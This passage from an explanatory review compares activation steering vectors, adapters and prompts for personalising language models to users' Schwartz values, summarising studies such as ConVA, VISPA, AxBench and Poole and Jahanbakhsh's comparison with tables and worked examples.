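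Researchers have to find the right strength for the added vector by trial. In a bachelor's thesis, *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) tested six strengths on Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector at seven middle layers. The vector came from pairs of chatbot replies in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated replies. The aim was to bring the toxicity of the model's answers closer to that of the replies people had preferred.

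| Strength | Average gap in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.0215 | 7.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0148 | |
| 0.6 | 0.0164 | |
| 1.0 | 0.0183 | |
| 1.5 | 0.0189 | 41 |
| 2.0 | 0.0199 | 48,581 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, so fluent text scores low. When the strength reached 2.0, the model was repeating strings of words. The best toxicity result came at a strength of 0.3, but only the improvement at 0.6 was statistically significant.

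Diaconescu attributes this to compounding errors. The model computes each token partly from stored results for earlier tokens, which steering has already shifted. In the invented example, a strength of 4 would turn (1, 2, 1) into (13, −2, 1), which is unlike the activation for any of the four texts. The later layers learned to process ordinary activations, so we have no reason to expect sensible output from one like this.

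Bas and Novak found a similar pattern with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how far it showed the behaviour, how coherent it was, and whether it kept to the question. For most behaviours the first score rose at low strengths, peaked, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at high strengths. So even the strength that gets the most security into Ben's answer has probably already made the answer worse. (A few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, did benefit from more strength.)

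Steering strengths aren't comparable between studies. In Abootorabi and colleagues' test on Qwen3.5-9B, steering worked best at a strength of 15 to 20, while Diaconescu's model had collapsed by 2. The effect of a given α depends on the vector's length, the number of layers it is added to, and the model. A setting such as "security: 2" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which vector it multiplies.

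### Can one tell in advance whether a vector will work?

Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found practically no correlation (−0.045) between how different the two sets of examples were and how well the vector steered, measured by the average score for the behaviour. More examples did help, at least for the one behaviour they show in detail, a vegan persona. With larger sets, the raw difference between the averages shrank, but the vector could be added at higher strengths before the answers degraded.

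Bas and Novak steered one model at one layer. They describe separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples showed the behaviour, so it isn't clear which of these fails to predict success. Their result is compatible with using separation to choose a layer, because that means comparing layers for the same value, while they compared behaviours at the same layer.

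The kind of behaviour seemed to matter more. Steered answers averaged 90.8 for personality traits such as extraversion, 67.1 for characters such as a pirate or a doctor, and 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Public figures also did worst when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength. But characters reached higher peak scores than personality traits there, so it's unclear which of those two responds better to steering.

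None of the 50 behaviours was one of Schwartz's values, but values are presumably more like personality traits than like specific people such as Marie Curie, which is encouraging for a security vector. However, the judge was a language model, and Bas and Novak point out that it may give the highest marks to a caricature.

### Adjusting the strength for each token

A vector added at a fixed strength is too strong for some tokens and too weak for others. It also acts on every question, even those unrelated to the value. Jin and colleagues' method, ConVA (controlled value vector activation), deals with both problems.

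It starts from the classifier that separates the two sets of texts at each layer. For an activation *h*, the classifier computes a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The higher the score, the more probable it is that the text expresses the value. The value vector is *w* divided by its own length, so it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. This replaces the difference between averages.

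Before the model answers, a separate program called a gate decides whether the question has to do with values at all. If it does, ConVA looks at each token and adds just enough of the vector to bring the score up to a threshold *s*₀:

ε = (*s*₀ − *s*) / ‖*w*‖,

where ε is the strength for that token and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. If the score is already above the threshold, ε is zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2, and that *w* has a length of 2. A token with a score of 1.2 (77%) then needs a strength of 0.5, one with a score of −1.8 (14%) needs 2.0, and one at 95% needs nothing. When Ben asks about the start-up, the model might get a strong push at the word where it would have started writing about the excitement of a new company, and none in a sentence about his pension. When he asks how far away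 the moon is, the gate should add nothing.

Jin and colleagues tested ConVA with 100 questions for each of Schwartz's ten values. One question was whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious holiday or save it for her child's education. On Llama 2 7B, three human raters judged that the answer favoured the intended value in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 52% for contrastive activation addition at a fixed strength. The raters found nearly all of ConVA's answers fluent, compared with about 86% of the answers from the fixed-strength method. Because ConVA also uses a different vector and several layers, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adjusting the strength.

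The gate preserved most of the model's accuracy on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The unsteered model got 47.6% right. Steering with ConVA lowered this to 27.2% without the gate, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and to 45.5% with the gate.

ConVA also worked against an opposing prompt. When Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who rejected a value and then steered it towards that value, it expressed the value about as often as without the hostile prompt. They present this as protection against malicious prompts, but it could also be a nuisance in a personal setting. If Ben wants one evening of enthusiasm about the start-up, asking for it in the prompt may not be enough, and someone would have to turn the vector off.

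The threshold makes a value present, but it doesn't reflect how much a person cares about it. Jin and colleagues steered one value at a time, and report that their early attempts to combine several values with given weights did not go well. Mara's profile would need such a combination, with strong self-direction, moderate stimulation and low tradition.

### Choosing which values to add

A system with many vectors also has to choose which ones to use for each question. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) chooses automatically from a pool of 31 values. Ten are Schwartz's, and the rest include cultural dimensions such as individualism, moral theories such as utilitarianism, and concepts such as karma and honour. A small language model scores how relevant each value is to the question, and VISPA keeps the top six. A steered Llama model then writes a short comment for each of the six,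 and a second model uses the comments to write the answer.

One test question was about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The first five are easy to justify, but achievement is harder.

Zheng and colleagues wanted models to represent many people's values, so they tested VISPA on a set of health questions called VITAL. They measured what share of the values relevant to a situation the answer covers, whether the answer reflects a requested value, and how closely the model's choices match the spread of answers in a population. VISPA raised the share of relevant values covered from 20.8% to 35.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 32.4% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, but role-play prompts covered more than VISPA on two of the seven models.

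Compared with using Schwartz's ten values every time, selection brought all six models in this test closer to the population's answers. It improved five of the six on requested values, with the largest gain on Qwen2.5 7B (from 57.9% to 63.5%), but coverage rose for only four, mostly by less than a point. Some of the benefit may come from the larger pool, since selection drew on 31 values rather than 10.

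The quality of the steered comments depended on how the vector was made. When it was the plain difference between averages, 11.9% of the comments were gibberish. A version that used a trained classifier reduced this to 0.7%, but 17.3% of its text was repetitive. Writing the six comments took 37 to 46 seconds per question on a single graphics processor.

VISPA selects values based on the question, not the person asking. For the start-up question, it might choose security, stimulation and achievement, and Ben and Mara would both get an answer covering all three. A personal version would also need to filter or weight the values according to the user's profile, much as targeted value prompting does with text.

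### Making a vector for one person

*Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting the weights from a quick quiz. The user picks one statement from each of about ten pairs, for example choosing between a statement in favour of sarcastic humour and one in favour of sincere, empathetic language. Each choice raises or lowers a score on a known dimension, and these scores determine which vectors the system adds and how strongly. A graph of labelled preferences would record the same information in a form that people can inspect.

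The pilot tested parts of this separately. Twenty people took the quiz, usually in under three minutes, and reported little confusion. Several also supplied two or three texts they liked and two or three they disliked, and Watson and colleagues made the vectors from those texts. The model was either GPT-2 or a 7-billion-parameter Llama, both old and small. About 70% to 85% of participants thought the vector brought the style or tone closer to what they had said they wanted.

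The pilot suggests that a handful of samples can shift a model's style in a direction people notice. It doesn't show that quiz answers can produce a useful vector, and most of the examples concern tone more than values. Half a dozen texts is also very few compared with the 100 matched pairs that Jin and colleagues used for each value. Texts that a user likes and dislikes will also differ in topic and length as well as in what she cares about.

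Diaconescu's thesis comes closer to testing the main idea, with toxicity in place of values. It builds a vector for each user from four shared ones:

*v*ᵤ = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + *w*₄*v*₄.

The shared vectors stand for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, and each user has their own weights *w*. One version learned the weights from about 26,800 choices between replies in PRISM. Another calculated them from the toxicity of the replies each user had rated badly. Diaconescu then tested whether steering raised the probability of the reply a user had preferred more than that of the one they had rejected. It did so 55.3% of the time with the learned weights and 59.9% with the calculated ones, compared with 50% by chance. The advantage over using a single vector for everyone was within sampling error.

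When a user's weights pointed in opposite directions, the added vectors partly cancelled and the model hardly changed. Something similar could happen with a user who values both security and independence. A written profile doesn't have this weakness, because it can at least list both as important, and the model can then discuss the conflict.

### Do the vectors form Schwartz's circle?

Combining value vectors would be more predictable if the vectors were related to each other as people's values are. Steering towards security should then also raise conformity, its neighbour on the circle, and lower stimulation. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with the nineteen refined values and a twentieth, objectivity.

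They placed the twenty values at equal distances around a circle, 18 degrees apart. If two values are *k* steps apart, the predicted similarity of their vectors is cos(*k* × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. They subtracted the average of the twenty vectors from each one, then calculated the actual similarity of all 190 pairs. Finally, they measured how well the ranking of pairs by predicted similarity agreed with the ranking by actual similarity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

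They also compared ways of making the vectors. Some are based on the activations for the two sets of texts, like the difference between averages. Others ignore this difference and adjust a vector by trial and error until the model prefers the intended answer. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| How the vector is made | Match with circle, pretrained model | Match with circle, instruction-tuned model | Extra choices of the intended answer, pretrained model |
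|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.24 | +11.7 points |
| Difference after splitting activations into simpler features | 0.51 | 0.33 | +10.0 points |
| Optimised to make the intended answer probable | 0.11 | 0.06 | +9.6 points |
| Optimised on preferred and rejected answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | +8.9 points |

The vectors based on activations partly reproduce the circle, and the optimised ones don't, even though they steer this model nearly as well. A vector can evidently make a model choose the secure job without being related to other values the way security is in people. Abootorabi and colleagues call such vectors shortcuts. They also claim that the two kinds steer comparably well, but this holds for only one of the two models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the optimised vectors added only 6 to 8 points, compared with 18 and 20 for the first two methods in the table.

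The match was better in larger models, rising from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.46 in the largest. It was worse after instruction tuning, and people normally talk to instruction-tuned models.

A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. The theory doesn't claim that the values are equally spaced, so even a perfect set of vectors might not reach 1. The very small p-values that Abootorabi and colleagues report probably overstate how certain the result is, because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were separate observations, when all of them come from the same twenty vectors. The numbers are also somewhat inconsistent, since the simple difference on Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.50 in one table and 0.37 in another. But the gap between the two kinds of vector remained with a new sample of texts and after a complete rewording, so it is unlikely to come from a few odd examples.

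Jin and colleagues found a rougher version of the pattern in Llama 2 7B. Values from the same part of Schwartz's circle tended to have similar vectors, but so did some opposed values, including security and self-direction. Some of this similarity may come from a component that all the vectors share, such as one for text about values in general. Abootorabi and colleagues remove this component by subtracting the average. Adding the security vector without that step also adds the shared component, so Ben could get more self-direction in his advice than he asked for.

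The vectors come from sentences about other people's decisions, so the circle shows how the model represents those sentences. People who write about security also tend to write approvingly of rules and warily of risk, and a model trained to predict their text has to learn these associations. The circle doesn't show that the model has values organised like ours, that it puts security above stimulation, or that it ranks values consistently at all.

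Changing the answers by adding a vector doesn't show that the model holds the value either. It shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but so can a direction for something that isn't a value, such as the double spacing vector that Bas and Novak used successfully on Llama.

The circle does help predict side effects. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards one value, the vectors that matched the circle better were also more likely to raise its neighbours and lower its opposites. A security vector that behaves as the theory predicts would lower stimulation, which suits Ben because he gives it a low priority, but it would also raise tradition, where he is near average. The circle describes how people's values tend to be arranged, and Ben's profile, like anyone's, departs from that pattern.

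### Who can add a vector?

These researchers steered only open models, so anyone with suitable hardware could do the same. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company has to add the vector itself or let users add it. Storage would be no obstacle, because a vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers that all users could share, and each user's profile would add only a few weights.

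Zheng and colleagues included ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in their tests, but they didn't steer it. The steered Llama model wrote the comments, and ChatGPT received them as text. Ben could benefit from a vector in this way without access to ChatGPT's activations, but his values would then reach ChatGPT through its context, as his custom instruction already does.

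## Which shifts values most: text, vectors or trained weights?

Adding a vector or training an adapter for Ben is only worthwhile if it does more than the sentence he can type himself. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the three methods by giving Llama 3.1 8B the same users' values as text, as vectors and as adapters, and then combining the text with each of the other two.

### The dilemmas and the users

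For the comparison, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini to write first-person dilemmas on which people with different values would want different advice. Each dilemma is built around two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. In one, the organiser of a summer festival must decide whether to let a water sports brand stage a night show in a bay where terns roost. Every dilemma ends with an open question and comes with two short replies, one for each value. The researchers used three OpenAI models to check that the two sides conflicted and that a reasonable person could defend either. The final set has 1,501 dilemmas covering 132 pairs of values.

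Poole and Jahanbakhsh took their users' value profiles from a representative sample of 959 people in the United States who filled in the 57-item questionnaire. They picked 152 profiles, eight for each of the nineteen values that could rank highest, and made each group of eight as varied as possible. The test therefore covers unusual people well, but its averages don't show what a typical American would get.

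The study used about five-sixths of the dilemmas to make the vectors and adapters, 132 to set the steering strength and layers, and another 132 for the test. Testing those 132 dilemmas for each of 152 users gave 20,064 answers per personalisation method.

### Picking two values for each question

A language model first rates how relevant each of the nineteen values is to the question: 1 if it is central, 0.5 if it is partly relevant and 0 if it is not. The system then multiplies this rating by the user's centred score,

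*s*ᵥ = *c*ᵥ × *r*ᵥ,

where *c*ᵥ is the user's score for value *v* and *r*ᵥ is the value's relevance. It keeps the two values with the highest *s*. Here is how this might work for the start-up question, with Mara's and Ben's scores from earlier and invented relevance ratings:

| Value | Relevance | Mara's score | Mara's product | Ben's score | Ben's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
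| Self-direction (action) | 1 | +1.25 | +1.25 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Stimulation | 0.5 | +0.58 | +0.29 | −1.08 | −0.54 |
| Tradition | 0 | −1.08 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

Mara's two targets are self-direction and stimulation. Ben's first target is personal security. Taken literally, the formula makes tradition his second target, because its zero is higher than two negative numbers, even though the question has nothing to do with tradition. This should be rare with all nineteen values, since most people will rate at least two relevant ones above their own average.

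The targeted prompt tells the model that the user "STRONGLY values" the two targets and defines them. It also names up to two relevant values that the user rates below average and tells the model to give them less priority. For Ben those are stimulation and self-direction. (The word "strongly" appears whatever the score, so Mara's moderate interest in stimulation would come across as a passion.)

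For steering, the system adds the vector for each of the two target values at about six middle layers. The adapter version loads the two matching adapters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh made the vectors and adapters from about 137 pairs of replies per value. Adapters trained on these short replies gave answers too brief to deal with the dilemma, so the researchers used DPO to train them on versions that GPT-4o had expanded into full advice. They stopped at two values because adding more vectors weakened each one and risked incoherent text.

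### What the comparison found

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared the order of the relevant values in the answer with their order in the user's profile, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of relevant values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Three values are relevant to Mara's question, in the order self-direction, stimulation, security. An answer that puts self-direction first but swaps the other two has Σ*d*² = 2 and scores 0.5. The right order scores 1 and the reverse order −1.

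They also measured how much the answer's relative emphasis on each relevant value differed from the user's, which should catch an answer that overemphasizes the top value. GPT-4o scored each answer's logic from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Rank correlation | Mismatch in emphasis (lower is better) | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
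| Full value profile as text | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Vectors alone | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.46 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.70 |
| Vectors and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

Age, gender, ethnicity and party gave the model almost no useful information. The targeted prompt and the adapters scored about the same, with a difference of 0.005. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't test that difference, but the 95% intervals for the differences they did test extend about 0.01 either way, so it could easily be noise. The vectors scored 0.036 lower, and that difference is probably real. On a narrower measure, the overlap between the user's top value and the answer's, the targeted prompt scored 0.348, the full profile 0.337, the adapters 0.335 and the vectors 0.322.

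Adding a vector or an adapter to good text produced large, statistically significant gains on this model, 0.106 for vectors and 0.150 for adapters. Replacing the text with either one produced no gain.

The combinations also had the lowest logic scores, though Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider all the averages adequate. When 52 people rated a sample of the answers, they gave the combination of adapters and prompt an average of 3.88, compared with 3.41 from GPT-4o. They gave the unpersonalised answers 4.10. They did not rate any steered answers, so the lowest score in the table has not been checked against human ratings.

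In one example dilemma, the user has been offered a funded six-month residency to document street vendors, but also organises medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and helps with a sister's newborn twins. The user's profile ranks achievement and self-direction near the top. The model advised staying at home when it had no profile or only demographics, but recommended the residency when it was given the user's values in any form.

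The model's reasons differed more than its recommendation did. With vectors alone, the answer covered only career growth and never mentioned the neighbours or the twins. With adapters alone, it acknowledged the commitments and suggested that the user's new skills might later help the neighbourhood. With the full profile, it listed the user's values by name, which the prompt had forbidden, and apparently took the value "face" to mean "face-to-face relationships". This is a single example, but an answer that leaves out half of the dilemma should get a lower logic score.

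### How much did the extra words matter?

The targeted prompt has an advantage over the vectors because it also names the values to play down. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the prompt without that part, on half as many answers, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, below the vectors alone (0.336) and the adapters (0.377). Text that names only the two targets therefore seems to move Llama less than vectors or adapters for the same targets.

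That comparison may be unfair in the other direction. The vectors and adapters come from pairs of replies in which one expressed the value and the other usually argued for something opposed to it, so they also push the model away from opposing values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh included the lower-priority values in the prompt partly for this reason. But the prompt names the values the user cares less about, while a vector pushes the model away from whatever tended to oppose the value in the training dilemmas. Neither version of the prompt therefore contains exactly the same information as the vectors.

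The shortened prompt also helps explain why the targeted prompt beat the full profile. The shortened prompt scored 0.295, no better than the full profile's 0.292, so picking the two most relevant values evidently wasn't enough by itself. The full profile does list low priorities, but the model may not make much use of them among nineteen values and their definitions. A short contrast between what matters to this user here and what matters less worked better.

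None of the eight conditions is an ordinary custom instruction. The full profile resembles one because it stays the same for every question. The vectors beat it on Llama, but they were also selected afresh for each question. When Ben asks about the start-up, his sentence about preferring security to excitement is closer to the targeted prompt, because it names his first target and one of the values to play down. It would be much less useful if he asked whether to report a colleague for fiddling expenses. A well-chosen custom instruction might therefore do about as well as the targeted prompt on the questions its author had in mind, and little better than no instruction on the rest, though the experiment didn't test this.

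### The order changes on other models

Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, another open model. They also ran the text conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model whose activations and weights they couldn't access.

| What the model received | Qwen3-8B: correlation | Qwen3-8B: logic | Gemini: correlation | Gemini: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.096 | 4.07 | 0.064 | 4.03 |
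| Demographics | 0.083 | 4.01 | 0.067 | 4.04 |
| Full value profile as text | 0.399 | 2.90 | 0.214 | 3.73 |
| Vectors alone | 0.343 | 3.24 | | |
| Targeted prompt | 0.541 | 3.49 | 0.354 | 3.67 |
| Adapters alone | 0.249 | 3.98 | | |
| Vectors and targeted prompt | 0.543 | 2.74 | | |
| Adapters and targeted prompt | 0.593 | 3.30 | | |

On Qwen, text shifts values most. Even the full profile beats the vectors and the adapters, and the targeted prompt is far ahead of both. Adding the vectors to the prompt raised the correlation by only 0.002 and lowered the logic score by three quarters of a point, while adding the adapters raised the correlation by 0.052. Poole and Jahanbakhsh searched less thoroughly for the best steering settings on Qwen, so the vectors may work better than these results show. They suggest that Qwen may respond better to explicit instructions, which leaves less for the other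 methods to add.

The targeted prompt reached 0.354 on Gemini, slightly less than on Llama. The Gemini results don't support the idea that custom instructions work better on all newer and larger models, as they did on Qwen. The targeted prompt again beat the full profile, so the advantage of a short, selected contrast holds on all three models.

A second comparison uses company values such as confidentiality and innovation. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, gave three open models 800 workplace situations, each labelled with the values it involves. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model found that it complied with every one of those values. These are the percentages of successes:

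| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| The relevant values as a prompt | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| An adapter | 63.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| A vector | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| The vector and the prompt | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

The prompt worked better than the vector on Qwen and Mistral but not on Phi, the smallest model at 3.8 billion parameters, where the prompt made results slightly worse. Combining the two worked best on every model, but the advantage over the prompt alone was large on Phi and wasn't statistically significant on Qwen or Mistral. The adapter did poorly, but Mittal and colleagues trained it to imitate the model's own compliant answers, a simpler method than Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, and never combined it with the prompt.

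Oddly, their vector carried no information about which values applied to a situation. To make it, they had a model answer each situation twice, once with a prompt that listed all the relevant values and once with one value missing, and kept the pairs in which the second answer failed on the missing value. They then averaged all these pairs into a single vector and added it in every situation. A version that used only the relevant values did no better. When they steered towards one value at a time, the other values changed at least as much as the intended one, which got worse on two of the models.

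The vector may therefore have made the models follow the listed values more closely in general. A similar effect could explain part of the gain from Poole and Jahanbakhsh's combinations, but not all of their results, because their vectors raised the correlation from 0.131 to 0.336 even when the prompt contained no values. Adding one person's vectors to another person's prompt would separate this effect from the vectors' own effect on values, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't test this.

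### Models rated the values

The figures in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's comparison depend on GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which may favour the adapters. The adapters were trained on expanded replies written by GPT-4o, a model from the same developer, and GPT-4o-mini may detect a value more readily when an answer expresses it the way GPT-4o would. The relevance ratings are also a weak point, because they determine both which values the methods aim for and which values count in the score. The score would therefore not reveal a mistake about which values a question involves.

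Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with human judgement. They asked 51 people to rate ten answers each, half of them unpersonalised and half produced with the targeted prompt. Ratings of the targeted values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on the six-point scale, a reported gain of 0.19 before rounding. Other relevant values stayed at about 4.0 and irrelevant ones at about 3.2. The prompt therefore had a small effect, less than a fifth of a point, and only on the intended values. The people's ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4o-mini's (0.48), though people also often disagree with one another about the values in a text.

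The study left out vectors and adapters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose the targeted prompt as the hardest case for the rater, on the grounds that it shifts the answers least and doesn't alter their style as fine-tuning can. That is a sensible way to test a rater. It also means that no person has confirmed the larger shifts from the combined methods, which are the main reason to bother with vectors or adapters at all. (Nor do any of these scores record whether users liked the advice.)

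### Whose values are hardest to match?

The methods didn't work equally well for everyone. Grouping the users by their top value gives these rank correlations on Llama, for seven of the nineteen groups:

| User's top value | Nothing about the user | Vectors alone | Targeted prompt | Adapters and prompt | Gain, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: dominance | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
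| Power: resources | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Personal security | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Benevolence: caring | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Universalism: nature | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

People who put self-enhancement (power or achievement) first got the poorest match from nearly every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that this comes from the model's training, which makes it helpful to others and cautious by default, so values that conflict with those habits are harder for it to express.

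The table partly supports this. Without any information about the user, the model's answers already lean towards the priorities of people who care most about nature or about those close to them, and slightly away from the priorities of people who want power. The tests by Kim and colleagues are also consistent with this, since some models still favoured benevolence and universalism when told to reject them.

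The last column shows that the best method improved the match more for the two power groups than for the people who care most about nature. The power groups ended up lower because they started lower, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh's phrase "hardest to steer" is misleading. Only achievement combines a low result with a small gain. The pattern is the same on Qwen, where the match for people who put dominance first rose from −0.04 to 0.52.

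Personal security doesn't fit the explanation well. People like Ben, who rank it highest, began at 0.04 and finished among the lowest, though a cautious model ought to suit them. Personal security is about one's own safety, so perhaps the model's concern for others matters more here than its caution. With only eight people in each group, it's hard to conclude more.

Self-interested advice also got lower marks for logic. When both targets were personal values such as power or self-direction, answers from the combination of vectors and prompt averaged 2.78, below the scoring guide's threshold for adequate. With the prompt alone, the gap between personal and social values was small (3.68 and 3.86). Poole and Jahanbakhsh think GPT-4o's scoring was biased against personal values, because the prompt changes which values an answer stresses, not how well the model reasons. A model may also argue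 less well for values it rarely defends. Their human check of logic can't distinguish these explanations because they report its results by method, not by value.

### When prompts beat vectors easily

The standard evidence against vectors used to be *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025). The benchmark took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two open models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and tested whether each concept could be brought into answers to unrelated requests. The concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activations into thousands of simpler features, and many were as narrow as the Golden Gate Bridge.

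A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it answered the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*),

which punishes a weakness in any one of them. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Prompts that GPT-4o-mini had written for each concept averaged 0.894. LoRA adapters averaged 0.615, the best trained vectors 0.543, and vectors made from the difference between averages only 0.239.

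The gap between prompts and vectors has since narrowed. Wu and other members of the same Stanford group changed how they trained the vectors (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*). For each request, they used one reply that expressed the concept and one that didn't. They trained the vector so that adding it made the reply with the concept more probable than the other, and removing its direction from the activations made the reply without the concept more probable.

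| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | | |
| Vector, new training | 0.606 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA adapter, new training | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

The first two columns are for layer 20. The two larger models were tested on fewer concepts and allowed longer answers, so scores are comparable within a column but not between the older and newer models. At layer 10 of the smallest model, the new vectors scored higher than the prompt (0.756 to 0.698). In models with at least 9 billion parameters, the prompt still scored highest, followed by the vectors and then the adapters. The prompt was also better at keeping a concept out of an answer.

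The prompt's score seems reliable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tested its own prompts on the 9-billion-parameter model and got 1.079, almost the same as the earlier score. Those prompts averaged 93 tokens, several times the length of Ben's sentence.

Later work has narrowed some of the gaps in the original AxBench ranking. The sparse autoencoder's own features scored only 0.165 in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought them close to the adapters' level by selecting and labelling the features more carefully. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that vectors trained to imitate the effect of a prompt beat prompting on some of the benchmark's concepts.

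AxBench doesn't test values closely. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that its concepts are often very fine-grained and that the requests weren't designed to test them. An answer can successfully include the Golden Gate Bridge just by mentioning it, but mentioning a value doesn't mean the advice follows it. For example, an answer can mention security several times and still tell Ben to join the start-up.

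Whether vectors beat prompting appears to depend on what is being steered. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a steering method that beats the strongest earlier vectors on AxBench by 48% to 70%, but prompting still does better. On tests of truthfulness, emotion and the "Big Five" personality traits, the new method beats prompting on all three models tested. Values are probably more like personality traits than like concepts such as bridges, so these results are more encouraging for value vectors than anything in AxBench.

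Poole and Jahanbakhsh computed their vectors directly from activations, as did Mittal and colleagues. The newer training methods might produce stronger vectors, but the optimised vectors that Abootorabi and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a plain difference between averages.

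## Does a prompted value work inside the model as a trained one does?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that adding vectors to a good prompt helped a lot on Llama 3.1 8B and hardly at all on Qwen3-8B. Text and vectors may have different effects inside Llama and much the same effect inside Qwen, but we can't tell from the models' answers.

One objection to custom instructions is that they only make a model act as if it had a value, whereas training gives it one. If so, we would expect the model to use different internal mechanisms when Ben's instruction leads it to favor security than when it favors security unasked. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in the activations in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*.

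### Two vectors for the same value

The researchers took 26,334 opening questions related to Schwartz's ten values from two public sets of chatbot conversations. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered the questions once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt that made one value a priority. They picked that prompt at random from 500 versions so the result wouldn't depend on one wording.

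GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Three people checked 300 of its labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. Han and colleagues then used the usual method of subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. This gives a trained-value vector, which they call "intrinsic", when applied to the answers without a value prompt, and a prompted-value vector when applied to the answers with one.

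Here, "trained" refers only to whatever values Qwen picked up in its general training. Nobody fine-tuned it to put security first, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did with their adapters.

### Removing the overlap

For each value, the two vectors point partly in the same direction. To find out what each can do without the other, Han and colleagues removed the overlap. If *t* is the trained-value vector and *p* the prompted one, the part of *t* that remains is

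*t*′ = *t* − (*t* · *p* / *p* · *p*) *p*.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. The fraction measures how much of *p* there is in *t*, and subtracting that much of *p* leaves a vector at right angles to *p*. Swapping *t* and *p* gives *p*′, the part of the prompted vector that remains after subtracting how much of *t* there is in it.

If *t* is the invented security vector from before, (3, −1, 0), and *p* is (3, −1, 2), then *t* · *p* and *t* · *t* are both 10. The part of *p* that lies along *t* is therefore *t* itself, and subtracting it leaves *p*′ = (0, 0, 2). In the other direction, *p* · *p* is 14, so we subtract 10/14 of *p* from *t*, and *t*′ is about (0.86, −0.29, −1.43).

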